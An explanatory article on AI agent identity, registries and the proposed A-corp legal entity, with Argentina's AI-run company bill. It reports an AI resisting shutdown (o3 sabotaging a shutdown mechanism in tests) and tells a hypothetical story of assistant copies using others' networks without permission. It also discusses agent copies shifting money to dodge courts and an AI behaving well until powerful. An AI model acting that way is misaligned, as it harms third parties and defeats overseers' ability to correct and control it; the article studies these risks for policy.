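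Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents. Such a registry would help an organisation find and stop its own agents, but would not give a regulator a national register. The EU's database of high-risk systems will list a hiring agent once, as a product, however many copies employers run. The hotel chain's purchasing agents would probably not be in it, since buying towels is not a high-risk use.

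The United States has no federal law on AI identity, and the work there is on standards. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST accepted comments until 2 April on how organisations should identify agents and issue, update and revoke the keys that agents use. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, says that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a project to demonstrate how agent identity could work.

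NIST staff have continued the work in a series of blog posts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) discussed how to design agent identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

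In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government had no unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies.

In its concept paper, NIST asks whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or should last only for a task. An agent with a fixed identity could build up a record and hold a licence for a year. An agent whose identity disappears when it finishes buying towels could do neither, although its credential could still show that the hotel chain or its purchasing deployment had a licence.

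## A legal entity for groups of AI agents

A register of agent IDs can list thousands of copies without settling which belong together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes to solve this problem by having AI agents act through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. The law would treat whatever the agents did in the company's name as the company's act, however many copies took part.

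### A break-in with too many suspects

The paper opens with a household in 2030 whose owner lets a Claude assistant speed up the internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself. Some test the connection, and others consult a service built on another company's model, GPT-7. A group of small Qwen agents examines the router and nearby networks, with help from an AI mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, without permission. The logs show that something calling itself a particular build of Claude approved one of the connections. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

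Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in this story. If each model is one actor, the household's Claude copies are the same actor as every Claude working for strangers, while the Claude and GPT copies that planned the connection together are different actors. If each instance is an actor, there are 18 separate Claude actors with one shared purpose, and some of the instances responsible may have stopped running before anyone noticed the crime. Counting conversations doesn't work either, because one request from the owner started work in several companies' systems, each with its own instructions. A long-running agent may also receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original is left.

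### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. Some agent IDs would provide this link, and a licensing scheme needs at least that. For example, if only licensed companies may offer medical agents, patients must be able to trace an agent to a licensed provider, and the government must be able to trace an unlicensed agent to whoever released it.

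Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals that the law can reward or penalise. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because the responsible human may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to check thousands of decisions. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who attacks someone. The law can punish the employee as well as the company because the employee knows about the plan and can choose not to carry it out.

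A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own money to Betty before a court can take it. To deter these twins, the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

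Copies of a model could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The increase might also be due to the more dramatic wording, so it is weak evidence about how copies would respond to a fine.

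### How an A-corp would work

Suppose the owner of the freight broker sets up an A-corp to book lorries and gives it £50,000.

1. The owner registers the company and discloses who owns it. The owners must be identifiable humans, and a change of ownership takes effect only when the registry records it publicly.
2. The registry stores the company's number and a public key for checking its signatures. The owner gives the matching private key to an AI manager.
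3. The manager signs each official act with a digital certificate, whether it is making a contract, paying a bill or settling a lawsuit. The law doesn't recognise an unsigned transaction as the company's.
4. The manager gives other AIs limited tokens. One might only request quotes, while another might spend up to £2,000 on a booking.
5. The haulier's software checks the signature and the spending limit against the registry, which the authors expect to take a fraction of a second.
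6. If the company breaks a contract or causes harm, the victim can sue it and a court can take its assets.

The technology is much the same as for agent credentials, but the legal effect is new. When an employee does something harmful, a court may have to decide whether the act was part of the job. An A-corp could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its orders, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate entity.

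The owner would normally risk only the £50,000. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if the owners gave the company too little money for its work, mixed its money with their own or used the company for fraud. Owners would also remain liable for their own negligence or for ordering the harm. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability if experience showed it was necessary.

The signature is most useful for contracts, because the haulier has a reason to check it before accepting a booking. In the household story, the neighbours' routers accepted default passwords and did not require a certificate, so investigators would still have to identify the agent that connected before they could find its company.

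### Would the company act as one agent?

Nobody would have to work out each AI's goals before registering the company. Arbel and colleagues expect coherent goals to emerge because agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and a manager that shares its key carelessly could lose both.

They imagine a Claude manager instructed to book a flight to Istanbul. Another Claude, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks to help. The manager can't be sure how far their goals overlap, so it first lets the newcomer research cars to the airport and gives it more authority only as trust grows. An AI with quite different goals could still do limited work in return for some of the company's computing power. If the manager trusts the wrong AI, the two may race to spend the company's money, and the company will fail. Over time, the surviving companies should be those whose AIs work towards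 the same ends.

The evidence for each step varies, and nobody has yet tested the whole process in a working A-corp.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents need resources | Certain for computing power, since no software runs without it |
| AI managers avoid acts that could cost the company its assets | An online simulation by the authors, in which language models respond to changing legal penalties |
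| Managers can recognise AIs that share their goals | Early research on models' knowledge of their own internal states, which says less about their knowledge of other AIs |
| Managers give the most authority to those AIs | Prediction, by analogy with company founders |
| Badly organised companies run out of money | Prediction, by analogy with competition between firms |
| The survivors have coherent goals and generally obey the law | Prediction |

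The last step is the weakest. Competition favours companies that stay solvent, but a company can stay solvent through undetected fraud, and an owner might keep putting money into a badly run company.

The threat of losing assets deters fraud less when the company has little to lose. Suppose a fraud would bring in £30,000, with a 50% chance that a court takes everything. A manager starting with £50,000 would end up with £40,000 on average and so lose by committing the fraud, but a manager starting with only £5,000 would end up with £17,500 on average and so gain. Regulators would therefore need to set a minimum amount of capital or insurance for risky work.

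### Why the authors want a mandate

Even if no law required registration, some customers would demand it because they would want a company they could sue. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. A dishonest agent can present false credentials. A money launderer may prefer an anonymous partner. An otherwise honest business may avoid checking because checks cost money and ignorance helps it escape blame.

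The proposal would eventually require AI agents to act through a registered A-corp whenever they take economically significant actions in public. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials. Penalties could include criminal charges for false credentials, exclusion of unregistered agents from the financial system, and shared liability for businesses that failed to check. A lighter version would cover only riskier areas such as finance, health care, driving and critical infrastructure.

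The authors say a shop would not ordinarily learn who was behind an agent, just as it needn't know much about a credit card holder. But they also want public records of ownership. If anyone could search the registry by company number, the shop could easily find the owner's name. Legislators would have to decide whether to restrict access to that part of the record.

### What would hold the licence

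Registering an A-corp would not license it, because nobody would have to examine its agents first. However, Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could later support licences that tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthy behaviour.

A regulator that licensed the broker's A-corp to book lorries could examine the company's owners, capital and spending controls, and test how the AI manager delegates work. If the regulator revoked the licence, it could also cancel the company's key. Every token that depended on the key would then fail at its next check, whichever model was using it. Other companies that used the same models could continue operating.

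An A-corp is meant to survive even if every AI inside it changes. This helps a haulier waiting for payment but makes the regulator's job harder, because the owner could replace the managing model a week after the tests and the company would keep its name, money and licence. The licence would therefore have to specify when a new managing model or new instructions needed fresh approval.

After a company's licence is revoked, its owner could register a second company and give the new company's key to a copy of the same manager, with the same instructions and memory. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that registration and capital requirements would discourage agents from creating endless companies, and that splitting up would make work harder. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This explains why a working company would not split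 into thousands, but a company that had lost its licence would need only one replacement. The paper lists identity-switching by criminals among the objections it will address, but doesn't return to the problem in its replies.

Copies of the same manager running two A-corps may, like the twins, not mind which one succeeds. One company could send its money to the other before a court seized it. Courts can reverse some of these transfers, but creditors must find them first. The incentives that may make each company coherent internally don't separate its goals from another company's. As with agent credentials, a regulator could check the owner and the managing configuration before licensing a new company. An owner could still avoid detection by using a friend's name, as people already do with ordinary companies.

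### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina has considered giving AI-run companies a legal form with fewer safeguards than an A-corp. Its existing law assumes that a company's members are either people or legal entities that people represent, as El Cronista explains. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to change this. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill would replace the 1972 company law and allow automated companies and decentralised autonomous organisations, which make decisions through software and usually record them on a blockchain.

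*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run. It could own assets and sign contracts, and it would not need human shareholders. Even the most autonomous form would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

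An A-corp, by contrast, must always have human owners, but their liability is normally limited. Suppose an Argentine company with no shareholders has only $20,000 but owes $500,000 to people its agents misled three years after it was founded. If the promoter is liable only for obligations that arose from forming the company, the victims may have to share the $20,000. If the company were an A-corp, the victims could also ask a court to make its owners pay, on the ground that they had given it too little capital.

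The bill would require a company to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and to pay from its assets for harm its agents caused. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues support the bill's basic idea but object that it lacks a registry of keys and disclosure of owners. They argue that without a way to trace an agent to its company, a victim might not know which company to sue.

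The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told the Senate there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised concerns about liability, money laundering, state control and jobs.

In August the government promised to change the bill. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said that the management of an automated company would have to include at least one legal person able to control its systems, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The newspaper concluded that this would rule out companies with no human involvement. But a "legal person" can be a company, so the final wording will determine whether victims can hold a human liable.

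The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate text in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), includes rules for identifying the people who ultimately own companies. Those rules would be closer to the A-corp's ownership disclosure.

The government's proposal was still a bill in late September, when Milei promised AI companies "limited liability" at the United Nations and to business audiences in New York, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026). Experts told the news agency EFE, in a report that ABC Color also carried, that the bill was a leap into the void.

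### Objections to legal personhood

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose comments on the Argentine plan also appeared in La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026), warned that corporate personhood would give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would work as a "leash". Registration would make an A-corp's wealth easier to see, but would not limit how much the company could gather or how it could use that wealth to influence politics. Arbel and colleagues would leave those limits to voters, who could tax A-corps, redistribute their profits or ban them from critical industries.

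The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because such businesses would be especially useful to criminals and could move to countries with weak rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country could refuse unregistered companies access to its markets and computing power. Refusing access would work less well against an agent that steals computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect a model that copies its own weights to struggle without money, but the agents in their opening story easily used networks they had not paid for.

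Other scholars would keep responsibility with humans. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do. According to Arbel and colleagues, Maarten Herbosch similarly argued in 2025 that AI agents' need for constant human consultation weakened the case for personhood. Arbel and colleagues call this argument dated, citing measurements by the research group METR that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. Longer tasks make human supervision harder, but an agent's ability to complete them doesn't show that it will respond to a lawsuit.

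The same paper describes Deven Desai and Mark Riedl's view that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents, and that the people and companies deploying them should remain responsible. Thin identity and human liability may be enough if those people and companies could prevent most harm with simple precautions. In the household story, the owner could hardly have checked every connection, but the assistant's provider could have barred it from joining networks with default passwords.

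Arbel and colleagues also answer the objection that they treat software as if it had human feelings. They say an agent needn't fear a penalty, as long as it changes course when the penalty would get in the way of its goal. But a copy that exists for two minutes may have no goal that a court judgment next year could affect. The threat would have to influence a longer-lived manager that controls the copy.

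Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI might behave well until it had enough power to act against humans, and that an A-corp would help it gather the resources to do so. Proponents of A-corps expect those that benefit from trade to help stop any that turn against the legal order. That is less reassuring if most A-corps run on the same model and share its faults.
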